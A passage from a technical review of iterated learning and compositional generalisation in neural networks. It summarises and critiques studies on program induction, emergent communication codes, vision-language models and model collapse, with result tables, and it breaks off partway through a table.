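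In their 2022 study of forgetting, Hattie Zhou, Vani, Hugo Larochelle and Aaron Courville examined an earlier image-recognition method that repeatedly resets part of a network and had seemed to improve generalisation. An ordinary network trained for the same total time did better. Any new test of the program loop should therefore match the total training time as well as the number of true programs.

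A generator can also start with the structure that the loop is supposed to produce. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (2023) reports perfect scores on two language benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, after training on 14 and 22 examples respectively. Its generator has abstract grammar rules built in and needs no chain of learners. The comparison isn't direct, since these tasks involve no images and the modules don't have to learn to process them. Still, when people already know a task's grammar, building it in seems more reliable than waiting for it to emerge.

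*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) still treats the question of when modules specialise as open, and examines how much specialisation depends on the structure of the data set. That structure is worth checking early when choosing a task for the loop, because giving each character two partners instead of one was enough to make most of Bahdanau and colleagues' runs succeed without any relearning.

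## Getting reusable parts without generations of learners

Networks can also develop reusable instructions without a chain of learners. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), which develops its own instructions and learns to carry them out in a single training run. The method never resets a network or has one learner teach another, and unlike Vani and colleagues' loop, it doesn't need any true programs.

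### How the Neural Language Interpreter works

In each task, the system receives a few pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every item in a list two places to the left. It has to apply the same rule to a new input. To do this, it writes a short program using a vocabulary of 512 tokens, which have no meaning at the start of training.

The program generator, which Macfarlane and colleagues call the inductor, processes each input–output pair separately and averages the results. It then assigns every token a probability at each position in the program. One token means "do nothing", so programs can be shorter than the maximum length.

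The executor starts with the new input and reads the program one token at a time. At each step, the same small network takes the current list and the next token and produces the list for the following step. Every intermediate list uses the same symbols as ordinary inputs and outputs, so a token operates on the same kind of list wherever it appears. This probably helps make the tokens reusable. Bahdanau and colleagues' modules also generalized better to new combinations when they passed less detail to each other.

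During training, each position holds a random blend of tokens instead of a single one, so ordinary gradients can pass through the program. The blends gradually sharpen towards single tokens. If the sharpening takes only 1,000 of the 100,000 training steps, accuracy is zero even on familiar tasks. Accuracy rises to 41% with 5,000 steps and 100% with 10,000 or more.

Training also hides one input–output pair from the inductor, and the executor has to produce the missing output. This supplies the expressivity pressure, because a program that fits several different rules will often give the wrong answer. A penalty on the number of distinct tokens supplies some compressibility pressure:

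penalty = Σₖ [1 − Π(1 − pₖ)]

Here pₖ is the probability of token *k* at one position, and the product covers every position in every program of the batch. The bracket is therefore the approximate probability that token *k* appears at least once. For example, a token with a probability of 10% at ten positions and zero elsewhere adds 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. (This is the appendix's version. The formula in the main text counts a token again for each position where it appears, so it wouldn't favour repeating a token over using a new one.)

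A language with a single token would minimise the penalty, so Macfarlane and colleagues weight the penalty by only 0.00001. With 512 tokens, the penalty can add at most 0.005 to the loss.

### Old instructions in new programs

Macfarlane and colleagues tested NLI on three kinds of unseen task. In one, it trained on shifts of one to five places and had to perform shifts of six to ten. In another, it trained on shifts of seven to nine and had to perform shifts of one to three. In the third, it trained on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a list, and had to combine them.

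The comparison includes a transformer that reads the examples and answers directly, and Latent Program Networks (LPNs), which don't execute a program step by step. The standard LPN represents a rule as a continuous vector, and the discrete version represents it as tokens. Every method in the table solved at least 99% of familiar tasks.

| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | New combinations |
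|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| LPN with gradient search | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Discrete LPN with gradient search | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| NLI without search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| NLI, sampling programs from the inductor | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| NLI with gradient search | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Gradient search improves the program without changing either network. It starts from 1,024 random variations on the inductor's first guess (8,192 for new combinations) and adjusts each one for 100 steps to bring the executor's outputs closer to those in the examples. The final program can still contain blends of tokens, because the executor runs it without rounding.

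The programs for the longer-shifts test show how NLI reuses its tokens:

| Shift | Program | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 231 | Yes |
| 2 places | 231 231 | Yes |
| 3 places | 231 231 231 | Yes |
| 4 places | 231 476 231 | Yes |
| 5 places | 231 476 476 | Yes |
| 8 places | 231 231 231 231 476 476 | No |

Token 231 shifts the list by one place and token 476 by two, so the last program shifts it by eight places in total. The code is regular but not as short as possible, since 476 alone would shift a list by two places. It also has many synonyms, because the order of the shifts doesn't matter. A score such as topographic similarity would probably underrate it.

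Without search, NLI failed on all the longer shifts. Its executor already had the instructions it needed, but its inductor had not learned to arrange them into longer programs. Bahdanau and colleagues' generator had a similar weakness on the CLOSURE test that joined a match and a position with "and". NLI overcomes this problem by searching, but the search requires examples with correct outputs at test time. Visual question answering doesn't provide such examples, so NLI can't directly replace the loop there.

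Search alone doesn't explain the success either, since it barely helped the LPNs. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed step-by-step execution, or the discreteness of either the programs or the intermediate results, average accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%. Accuracy was 76% without randomness in the inductor's token choices and 24% without the "do nothing" token.

Removing the token penalty caused only a small drop. The penalty helped with shorter shifts, where NLI has to find instructions smaller than any rule it trained on, but made no difference to longer ones. The pressure toward compressibility in this system therefore seems to come mostly from the architecture.

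These tasks are small, and the averages come from three runs. Macfarlane and colleagues also tested NLI on DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs. A program might, for example, sort a list, add one to each number and sum the results. NLI performed about as well as ExeDec, a system that learns from true programs. NLI handled longer programs better than the LPN, but the LPN was better when familiar kinds of operation came in a new order. NLI's tokens can't take arguments, so it has no general instruction for "add *k*", and its programs can't branch.

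### A discrete channel is not enough

Capone (2026) found in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* that a similar pair of networks can pass on new rules without developing reusable parts. A speaker saw examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and sent eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32 to an executor. The executor, which had not seen the examples, then applied the rule to a new grid.

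On three-step rules that never appeared in training, the pair produced the whole grid correctly 19.1% of the time when gradients passed through the symbols and 15.8% when the speaker learned only from rewards. But the message for a two-step rule contained the message for one of its steps in only 2% and 4% of cases, against about 1% by chance, and PosDis was close to zero. Capone's executor also reads one symbol at a time, but it doesn't have to turn each intermediate result back into an ordinary grid. This may be why its symbols didn't become separate instructions, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

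Reward-only training also tended to produce a degenerate code. When all the rules were present from the start, the speaker sent almost the same message for each one, and accuracy on new three-step rules was 2.3%. Two changes improved this without new learners. Starting with single operations raised accuracy to 15.8%, and adding a term to the speaker's loss that favoured different messages for different inputs raised it to 15.0%.

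Capone also checked whether the held-out rules were new. Training included rotated, reflected and recoloured grids, so many held-out rules had already appeared in another form. Only 6 of the 212 held-out pairs of operations and 100 of the 300 held-out triples were new transformations. Anyone who augments training data this way should run the same check before reporting held-out accuracy.

Discrete messages can still help networks generalise. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, compared networks that reconstruct an image from a discrete message with networks trained by two methods that encourage each number in a continuous vector to represent a separate attribute. They trained each network on 10% of the images, froze it, and trained a simple linear model to read the attributes from its representation. The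 message-based networks did better on new combinations of attributes. However, the layers just before or after the bottleneck generalised better than the bottleneck itself, and existing compositionality scores did not predict accuracy. The results support training with discrete messages, but don't show that the messages had reusable parts.

### Retraining a model on its own programs

*Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* comes closer to iterated learning. Its model first learns to write programs by training on a large set of random programs, each paired with example inputs and outputs. The model then writes a new program for each training task. New programs that pass all the examples and some extra test cases replace the originals, and the model retrains on the revised set.

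Besides getting shorter, the programs became less varied in structure. In Karel, a language for controlling a simulated robot, nearly half of the rewritten programs had no loops or conditions. In a simple subset of C, one random program used a loop and a condition to set the third item of a list to 2. The first model replaced them with an assignment but still created an unnecessary variable, which the retrained model left out. The second round on Karel made some programs slightly more complicated again, because overly simple ones failed the extra test cases.

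| Training data | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel, all programs | 86.0% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Karel, 10% of programs | 70.9% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| C, all programs | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| C, 10% of programs | 11.9% | 39.6% | 41.7% |

The jump from 11.9% to 39.6% may be misleading. A model that solved so few tasks could hardly have rewritten enough programs to cause that jump, so the rewritten programs probably came from a model trained on the full set. The Karel results may also belong to a different model, since their starting accuracy and exact-match rate are identical to those listed for Exec, an earlier system that runs partial programs in a real interpreter.

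Under a broad definition, this is iterated learning, since each model learns from its predecessor's output. It doesn't clearly meet De Ponte and colleagues' definition, in which a pupil starts with no knowledge of the language and sees only part of it. The retrained model receives a program for every training task, and the paper doesn't state whether it starts with new weights. The meanings of the instructions are fixed in advance, so the method can find simpler programs but can't invent new parts. Much of the simplification happened before any retraining, when the first model wrote shorter programs than those it had learned from.

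### Learning the parts first

Composition through Decomposition (*CtD*) teaches single concepts before combinations. In the first step, the speaker sees 20 images that share one concept, such as "blue". It averages its representations of them, which blurs everything but that concept, and sends the closest entry from a learned codebook. The listener must pick a matching image from among 20 others. In the second step, the images share several concepts, and the speaker sends several codebook entries at once.

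The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations. Guessing would score about 5%.

| Data | Combinations only | Concepts, then combinations | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured shapes | 26% | 99% | 81% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| QR codes | 98% | 95% | 48% |

The last column is the best evidence for the method. On the first three data sets, networks that had never trained on combinations did much better than networks that had trained only on them, so extra training time can't explain the difference.

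The QR codes contain the same five attributes as the lists, but the attributes aren't visible as separate features. Networks trained on combinations still identified the images almost perfectly, but their messages had no consistent parts. Changing one attribute from "ceramic" to "leather" changed all five symbols in the message. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments with counted objects, the input format affected which communication code the networks developed.

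The method depends on people sorting the training images by concept. When the speaker saw one image at a time instead of at least two that shared a concept, compositionality scores for the lists fell almost to chance. The researchers also set the message length to the number of concepts in each phrase. The results therefore show that networks can combine concepts people have picked out for them, but leave open whether they can find useful concepts by themselves.

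### Practising on many small languages

Meta-learning for compositionality, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2023, trains one network on a long series of small artificial languages. In each language, made-up words stand for colours, and function words repeat or rearrange those colours. The network is given 14 phrases with their translations and must translate new phrases with its weights fixed.

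Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their transformer translated 95.2% of new phrases correctly, but 178 of the benchmark's 200 test languages used combinations of rule forms that had already appeared in training. Accuracy also fell from 98.4% for two-word phrases to 64.5% for eight-word phrases, although training included both lengths.

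The clearest failure involved two functions, *f*, which reverses its arguments, and *g*, which keeps them in order. The examples demonstrated both functions and both ways of combining them in pairs. The transformer solved the inner and outer parts of an *f–g–f* phrase separately in 98.8% of cases, but never translated the whole phrase correctly. About 80% of its answers matched the output of *f–f–f*. For *g–f–g*, it solved both parts every time but the whole phrase only 2.6% of the time.

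Willkomm and colleagues found similar limits in the three models that Lake and Baroni had released, so an unlucky training run doesn't explain them. Training on a wider range of languages might fix this particular failure. But a high benchmark score doesn't show that a network can combine rules it has learned separately.

### Choosing without a direct comparison

These methods each have something in common with iterated learning:

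| Method | Shared with iterated learning | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | A discrete code, pressure to reuse tokens and a task that penalises ambiguity | Teaching between learners, resets and a transmission bottleneck |
| Retraining on own programs | Learning from a predecessor's output, with a check that programs still work | A clear bottleneck or reset, and a code that can change its basic parts |
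| Composition through Decomposition | A reference game with discrete messages | Relearning by new learners |
| Meta-learning for compositionality | Repeatedly learning an unfamiliar code from a few examples | Transmission, since a fixed set of human-written rules generates every language |

None of the four papers compares its method with iterated learning on the same task, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The closest is Kaszyński's video experiment, in which LazImpa produced no compositional codes, but LazImpa was designed to shorten messages.

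The accuracy figures don't show which method is better, because NLI's 99% on shifted lists relies on a large search guided by correct outputs, while the loop's 97.1% on SHAPES relied on true programs during training. It is also unknown whether adding a chain of learners would improve any of these methods. NLI does show that reusable parts can emerge without generations of learners, at least on simple list tasks.

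For now, the choice of method depends mainly on the available data. NLI suits tasks that come with worked examples at test time, and Composition through Decomposition suits data that people can sort by concept. The reference-game version of iterated learning doesn't need worked examples or data that can be sorted this way.

NLI's networks would be good for testing iterated learning directly, because the inductor and executor match the two roles in Vani and colleagues' loop. One group of networks could train as usual, while in a second group, given the same total training time, each new inductor would learn from its predecessor's programs. The most informative result would be accuracy on longer shifts without search, where the ordinary inductor scores zero.

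## Applying the loop to image and molecule networks

Each new network in a chain of learners can copy any output of an old one, not just messages or programs. This includes the internal representation that an ordinary network computes on the way to its answer. A 2023 study used the loop this way to predict properties of images and molecules, and a 2024 study used it to match photographs with captions.

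### Splitting one network in two

Ren, Galkin and colleagues split a network into a backbone, which turns an input into a representation, and a task head, which turns the representation into an answer. The backbone takes the speaker's role and the head takes the listener's. The researchers want the representation to have separate parts for separate attributes, such as colour and size.

To make the representation nearly discrete, they end the backbone with a simplicial embedding. This layer produces *m* groups of *v* numbers and applies a softmax to each group:

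z̄ᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ / τ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the *j*-th number in group *i*, and τ is a temperature. Each group works like one position in a message, and its *v* numbers are converted into the probabilities of *v* symbols. If a group contains 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first symbol more than 99%. If the temperature is too low, the gradients vanish.

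*Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification* (Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the layer for networks that learn from unlabelled images. The layer alone, without the loop, raised the accuracy of seven methods for training such networks by 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Any test of the loop therefore needs a control with the layer but no generations.

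Each generation of the 2023 method has two phases:

1. *Imitation.* A new backbone with random weights learns from the old one. For each training input, the old backbone's probabilities are used to draw one symbol per group, and the new backbone learns to predict these symbols. This phase supplies the compressibility pressure.
2. *Interaction.* The new backbone gets a new head with random weights, and both train on the task's true labels. This supplies the expressivity pressure, because the head can't give different answers for inputs that have the same representation.

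The trained backbone then teaches the next one. The first generation has no teacher, so it skips the imitation phase. With a large model, the new backbone can start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of random weights.

The published pseudocode appears to contain two misprints that need correcting before use. It resets the head before every batch, so the head would never learn anything. The imitation loss also lacks a minus sign, so minimising it would train the new backbone to avoid its teacher's symbols.

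### Pictures with known attributes

Ren, Galkin and colleagues first used 3dShapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The network had to predict a weighted sum of four attributes: the hues of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's size. These attributes have 8,000 combinations, and no combination appeared in both training and testing. The object's shape and orientation also varied but didn't affect the sum.

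The experiments compared five methods: an ordinary network, the loop alone, the discrete layer alone, the loop and layer together, and a network that learned the true attributes before the task. The last did best, but the true attributes are rarely available. The loop and layer together came second. According to the paper's main text, neither alone improved performance on unseen combinations.

The appendix gives errors for the other four methods on three data sets. MPI3D contains photographs of objects that vary in colour, shape and position, and dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in size and position. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, after training on half of the combinations.

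| Method | 3dShapes | MPI3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.90 | 61.95 | 7.91 |
| Loop only | 7.54 | 57.34 | 3.68 |
| Discrete layer only | 5.15 | 57.69 | 7.67 |
| Loop and discrete layer | 1.27 | 40.33 | 2.49 |

The combination was best on every data set. It cut the error by 84% on 3dShapes, 35% on MPI3D and 69% on dSprites.

The claim that neither part helps alone is too strong. On dSprites, the loop alone produced more than three-quarters of the total improvement. Those experiments used a four-layer network instead of the larger ResNet18, so either the images or the network could explain the difference. On 3dShapes, the discrete layer alone cut the error by about a third, but with only four runs, that reduction could be due to chance.

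The share of combinations seen in training matters here too. With 10% of the 3dShapes combinations, the full method still cut the error from 57.9 to 17.5. With 2%, the error fell only from 355.5 to 221.0, and the results varied widely between runs. Each individual value, such as red, must also appear in training for any method to learn what it looks like.

The representation also came to resemble the true attributes more closely. Topographic similarity kept rising with the loop, whereas with the discrete layer alone it levelled off after about 200 epochs and then slowly fell.

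### Why imitation might need discrete targets

Ren, Galkin and colleagues explain the benefit of combining the two parts in terms of the old backbone's confidence. Suppose it has learned to use symbol 0 in the first group for blue objects, but is unsure about a blue apple because apples are rarely blue. It samples 0 for a blue circle almost every time, so the new backbone learns that symbol quickly. The symbol sampled for the blue apple keeps changing, which makes it hard to memorise. When the sample is 0, the new backbone retains it more easily because what it learns from other blue objects carries over to the apple.

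New backbones did learn symbols faster when their teachers were more confident. This is weak evidence, because a label that keeps changing is hard to learn whether or not it breaks a pattern. A better test replaced the sampled symbols with the most probable ones, which removed the effect of the teacher's uncertainty. Error on unseen combinations increased greatly.

This result seems to conflict with seeded iterated learning, where students did better with only the teacher's most probable message than with its full probabilities. The two methods' different aims may explain the conflict. Lu and colleagues wanted to preserve English, so the teacher's uncertainty was mostly noise. Here, uncertainty may indicate which parts of the code most need to change.

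However, sampling may not be essential. The new backbone's gradient, averaged over many samples, is the same as the gradient it would receive from the teacher's full probabilities. Training on those probabilities directly would show whether sampling matters or only the softmax layer and its loss do. The loop-only control doesn't test this because it has no discrete layer and trains the student with a squared-error loss.

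### Molecules, where the true attributes are unknown

Ren, Galkin and colleagues then tested the method on three sets of molecules. The task for molhiv, with about 40,000 molecules, is to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. The task for molpcba, with about 400,000, is to predict the results of 128 laboratory tests. The task for PCQM4Mv2, with about four million, is to predict an energy gap that is slow to calculate by traditional methods. The test molecules have different structural frameworks from the training molecules, so a network has to apply what it learned about parts of molecules to new arrangements of those parts.

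The table gives averages over five runs for two standard types of graph network, GCN and GIN. The molhiv scores measure how well the network ranks active molecules above inactive ones, and random guessing would score 50. The molpcba scores are average precision. The PCQM4Mv2 scores are errors on the validation set, so lower is better.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary | Discrete layer only | Loop and discrete layer |
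|---|---|---|---|---|
| molhiv | GCN | 76.25 | 78.40 | 79.09 |
| molhiv | GIN | 76.99 | 78.21 | 78.61 |
| molpcba | GCN | 22.13 | 25.89 | 27.15 |
| molpcba | GIN | 22.64 | 25.66 | 28.02 |
| PCQM4Mv2 | GCN | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| PCQM4Mv2 | GIN | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.098 |

On molecules, unlike on images, the discrete layer alone produced more than half of the improvement in five of the six rows. An extra layer without the softmax helped much less, so the added weights don't explain the discrete layer's effect. The loop's additional gain is fairly clear on molpcba, and on PCQM4Mv2 with GIN. On molhiv, it is small compared with the variation between runs.

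A harder version of the test removed the half of the training molecules that most resembled the validation and test molecules. The loop did not consistently help more on this version, as it should have if it mainly helps with new combinations. On molpcba, it raised the score by 2.4 points with GIN but lowered it by 0.2 points with GCN.

Nobody knows the true attributes behind these properties, so topographic similarity can't be calculated. The researchers instead froze each backbone and trained a linear model to detect ten known structures, such as benzene rings, from its representation. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, backbones trained on molhiv averaged 0.801 without either change, 0.836 with the discrete layer and 0.878 with both. These scores show that the representation contains useful chemical information, but they don't show that each structure has its own part of the code.

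The choice of task mattered more than the loop. After training on a tenth of molpcba, an ordinary backbone scored 0.895 when its task was all 128 laboratory tests, while a backbone with the loop and discrete layer scored 0.867 when its task was a single test. Ren, Galkin and colleagues conclude that a richer task increases the expressivity pressure. They say the method's main drawback is training time, because each generation relearns some of the same features.

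### Resetting the text encoder in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. It trains on photographs with captions, and each encoder turns its input into a vector. For image *i* in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(f(uᵢ) · g(vᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(uᵢ) · g(vⱼ) / τ)]

where f(uᵢ) is the image's vector, g(vⱼ) is the vector for caption *j*, and τ is a small constant. The loss is low when the image matches its own caption better than the others.

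Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that ordinary CLIP training is a kind of reference game. The batch provides the candidates (1,024 in their experiments), so the training already has an expressivity pressure. They added new learners by repeatedly replacing the text encoder.

They also added a codebook of 16,384 vectors, which acts as a shared vocabulary for images and captions. Each code's score is its highest similarity to any patch of the image or, for a caption, to any token. The sparsemax function turns these scores into weights, most of them zero, and the encoder outputs the weighted sum of the codes. The result is sparse but not discrete, because the weights are continuous.

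After 6,000 steps of normal training, each generation runs as follows:

1. Replace the text encoder with one that has random weights, and keep the image encoder.
2. Train the new text encoder to imitate the old one for 1,000 steps, with the codebook frozen.
3. Train both encoders and the codebook on images and captions for 5,000 steps.

Both phases are short, so the new text encoder only partly learns the old code. The last generation trains for an extra 12,000 steps.

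### Gains on altered captions

Zheng and colleagues trained the models from scratch on CC3M and CC12M, which contain roughly 3 million and 12 million captioned images, and tested them on four benchmarks. In CREPE and SugarCrepe, the model has to choose the right caption for an image over altered versions, such as one that says "round pizzas" on "square plates" when the image shows square pizzas on round plates. In Cola and Winoground, it has to match captions to the right images among similar ones.

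NegCLIP, one of the comparison models, trains directly on altered captions. The averages below are recalculated from the paper's individual scores because some of its printed averages don't match them. For example, the ordinary CLIP average on CC3M should be 30.3 instead of 28.3.

| Training data and test | CLIP | CLIP with codebook | NegCLIP | Codebook and loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, all ten compositional scores | 30.3 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
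| CC3M, SugarCrepe | 59.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| CC3M, Winoground | 8.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| CC3M, ordinary recognition | 22.3 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 24.1 |
| CC12M, all ten compositional scores | 35.1 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| CC12M, SugarCrepe | 65.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| CC12M, Winoground | 7.2 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| CC12M, ordinary recognition | 35.7 | 38.9 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

The comparison with the codebook model best isolates the loop's own effect. On average, the loop added 3.1 points with CC3M and 2.0 with CC12M.

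The abstract reports SugarCrepe gains over ordinary CLIP of 4.7% with CC3M and 4.0% with CC12M, but the first figure is a relative increase and the second is in percentage points. The score rose by 2.8 points (4.7%) with CC3M and by 4.0 points (6.1%) with CC12M.

On average across 18 image-classification data sets, the loop lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with the codebook alone, but it still beat ordinary CLIP. Results on individual data sets varied much more. With CC12M, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 32.5% on CIFAR-100 but rose by about four points on several other data sets.

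#### What the ablations show

Zheng and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using CC3M:

| Version | Compositional average | Recognition average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.4 | 24.2 |
| Generations of 3,000 steps | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| Generations of 12,000 steps | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| Image encoder reset instead | 33.9 | 24.0 |
| Encoders reset in turn | 30.7 | 21.4 |
| Codebook not frozen during imitation | 31.9 | 24.0 |
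| No codebook | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Smoothness penalty instead of the loop | 27.8 | 21.0 |

Without the codebook, the loop did no better than ordinary CLIP. This agrees with the 3dShapes result, where the loop also needed a restricted representation. Resetting the image encoder worked almost as well as resetting the text encoder. The paper gives no error bars for these scores and warns that training can be unstable, so differences of half a point mean little.

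The smoothness penalty tests whether smoothness explains the gains. Zheng and colleagues estimated how strongly small changes in the input could affect the output, and found that this sensitivity fell over the generations. Forcing a network to be smooth did not have the same benefit. But the smoothed model was apparently ordinary CLIP without the codebook, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary CLIP than with the full method.

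The loop also made the image representations easier to learn. Zheng and colleagues froze the image encoder and codebook and trained a new text encoder to match them. The text encoder learned faster and reached higher accuracy when the image encoder had been trained in the loop, and image encoders from later generations were easier to learn from than earlier ones. This is direct evidence of compressibility pressure, though an easily learned representation isn't necessarily compositional.

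### Can these benchmarks be trusted?

Altered captions are often strange enough to reject without the picture. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, cite a benchmark that changes "The boy is playing in the park" to "The park is playing in the boy". They trained models to judge how plausible a caption is and tested them on SugarCrepe without the images. These models scored 79% to 82%, compared with 73% for OpenAI's CLIP, which was given the images.

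The problem is worst for SugarCrepe questions that add a detail to the caption, where the blind models scored at least 97%. But the loop's gains over the codebook model don't come mainly from these questions. With CC3M, the loop gained 0.2 points on added details and 2.2 on replaced words. With CC12M, its largest gain was 3.4 points on swapped words. So guessing from the text doesn't obviously explain the improvement. Testing the trained models with unrelated images would check this directly.

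Another criticism is that a model can learn to reject any altered caption, even when the meaning stays the same. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added captions that were reworded but still correct, such as "chestnut grass" for "brown grass". The model had to rank both correct captions above the wrong one. On replaced words, CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained on altered captions, fell from 87.6% to 48.9%. People scored 97% on both tests.

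Part of each drop is automatic, because the chance score falls from 50% to 33%. That could account for all of CLIP's drop, but not for DAC-LLM's drop of 39 points. The criticism applies most directly to models trained on altered captions, such as NegCLIP. Zheng and colleagues' model isn't trained on them, which is a point in its favour, but Kamath and colleagues didn't test that model. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe++, also includes a correct caption in different words. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this benchmark as a harder and more meaningful test. It would be a good benchmark for retesting the loop.

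Udandarao and colleagues recommend tests like Winoground, where the model has to match two captions with two images. But the loop's Winoground results are hard to interpret. Random guessing picks the right image for both captions 25% of the time, well above the 13.3% in the table. Models can score below chance because they often give the same image the higher score for both captions, which counts as a failure. Winoground also has only 400 items, so the gain from 8.8% to 13.3% is 18 more correct answers.

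### Newer models and larger experiments

Newer models of the same type have improved only slightly on this test. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports image-choice scores of 11.0% for CLIP, 13.25% for SigLIP 2 and 17.0% for the largest version of SigLIP 2. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) raised the overall CREPE score of OpenAI's CLIP from 41.0 to 43.9 by further training, without a chain of learners.

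General-purpose models that process both images and text do far better. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report in *Test-Time Matching* that GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% on Winoground's strictest measure, which requires choosing both the right images and the right captions, compared with an estimated human score of 85.5%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models probably do better, but no comparable scores for 2026 models seem to have been published.

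Zhu and colleagues also argue that the strict measure underestimates what models can do. GPT-4.1 scores 91.38% when it only has to choose the better of the two ways to pair the captions with the images. They present this as the first result above human level. The comparison is uneven because the human estimate uses the strict measure, where guessing scores 17%, compared with 50% on the pairing measure.

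Zheng and colleagues motivated their method partly with the claim that larger models and more data don't improve compositionality. GPT-4.1's score weakens that claim, though the score may not be due to scale alone, since GPT-4.1 also differs from CLIP in design and training.

No later study seems to have applied the loop to a vision-language model on a larger scale. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses the discrete layer separately from the loop, in reinforcement learning.

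## Language models trained on their own output

Researchers set up all the chains described so far on purpose, but similar chains can form by accident. As language models fill the web with text, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on generated data get worse, an effect called model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages, in which errors first build up until the model drifts from the original data, and rare events then disappear for good.

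When language models are trained in a chain, each on the previous model's output, nobody has to understand the text. Kirby and colleagues ran chains of people who learned a language but did not use it to communicate, and the languages became degenerate. If the comparison holds, the output of language models should also become degenerate.

### How self-training matches iterated learning

| Iterated learning | Language models |
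|---|---|
| Learner | A model |
| Teaching data | Text sampled from the previous model |
| Transmission bottleneck | The number of passages, the length of training, the sampling temperature and any filter |
| Reset | A return to the original pretrained weights |
| Communication | Usually missing |

Temperature is an unusual kind of bottleneck. A language model gives every possible next token a probability pᵢ, and sampling at temperature τ changes this to

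pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/τ)

Suppose a model chooses between two phrasings with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes the first one 69% of the time. If each later model copies the proportions in its training data exactly and samples at the same temperature, the share rises to 84% in the next generation and 96% in the one after. At a temperature of 0.8, it takes ten generations to reach 98%. At a temperature of 1, the proportions change only through sampling error, which doesn't systematically favour either phrasing, even when the sample is small. A temperature below 1 increases the share of the more common phrasing, however many passages the next model sees.

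An important limit of the comparison with iterated learning is that a pretrained language model has already learned English from human text, while a new speaker in a reference game has no prior knowledge. If every generation starts from the same pretrained weights, that knowledge re-enters the chain each time. The training data may also retain some human text. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), for example, each model continues a human-written opening, which stays in the next model's training data. Such chains can show how existing structure changes, but not how reusable parts emerge from nothing.

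### Structure rises, then falls

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo and colleagues ran this experiment with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. They started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. Each of the ten generations then had three steps:

1. The latest model continues 50,000 short prompts. The temperature is 0.8, and the least likely tokens, which together make up 5% of the probability, are excluded.
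2. In some conditions, a filter discards 30% of the passages.
3. The original pretrained model trains on the remaining text for three epochs and becomes the next writer.

They ran each condition with five random seeds. To score compositional structure, they adapted topographic similarity to sentences. "Mary gave a book to John" and "A nurse gave a blanket to the child" count as similar in meaning because both have a giver, a gift and a recipient. The two sentences also share a grammatical template, so the pair raises the score. As a second test, they had each model translate new sentences from the COGS benchmark into logical formulas after seeing five examples.

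The table gives the results for LLaMA-2. The comprehension filter keeps the 70% of passages that score best on three tests of whether a reader could understand them.

| Generation | Structure, no filter | Structure, comprehension filter | COGS, no filter | COGS, comprehension filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
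| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

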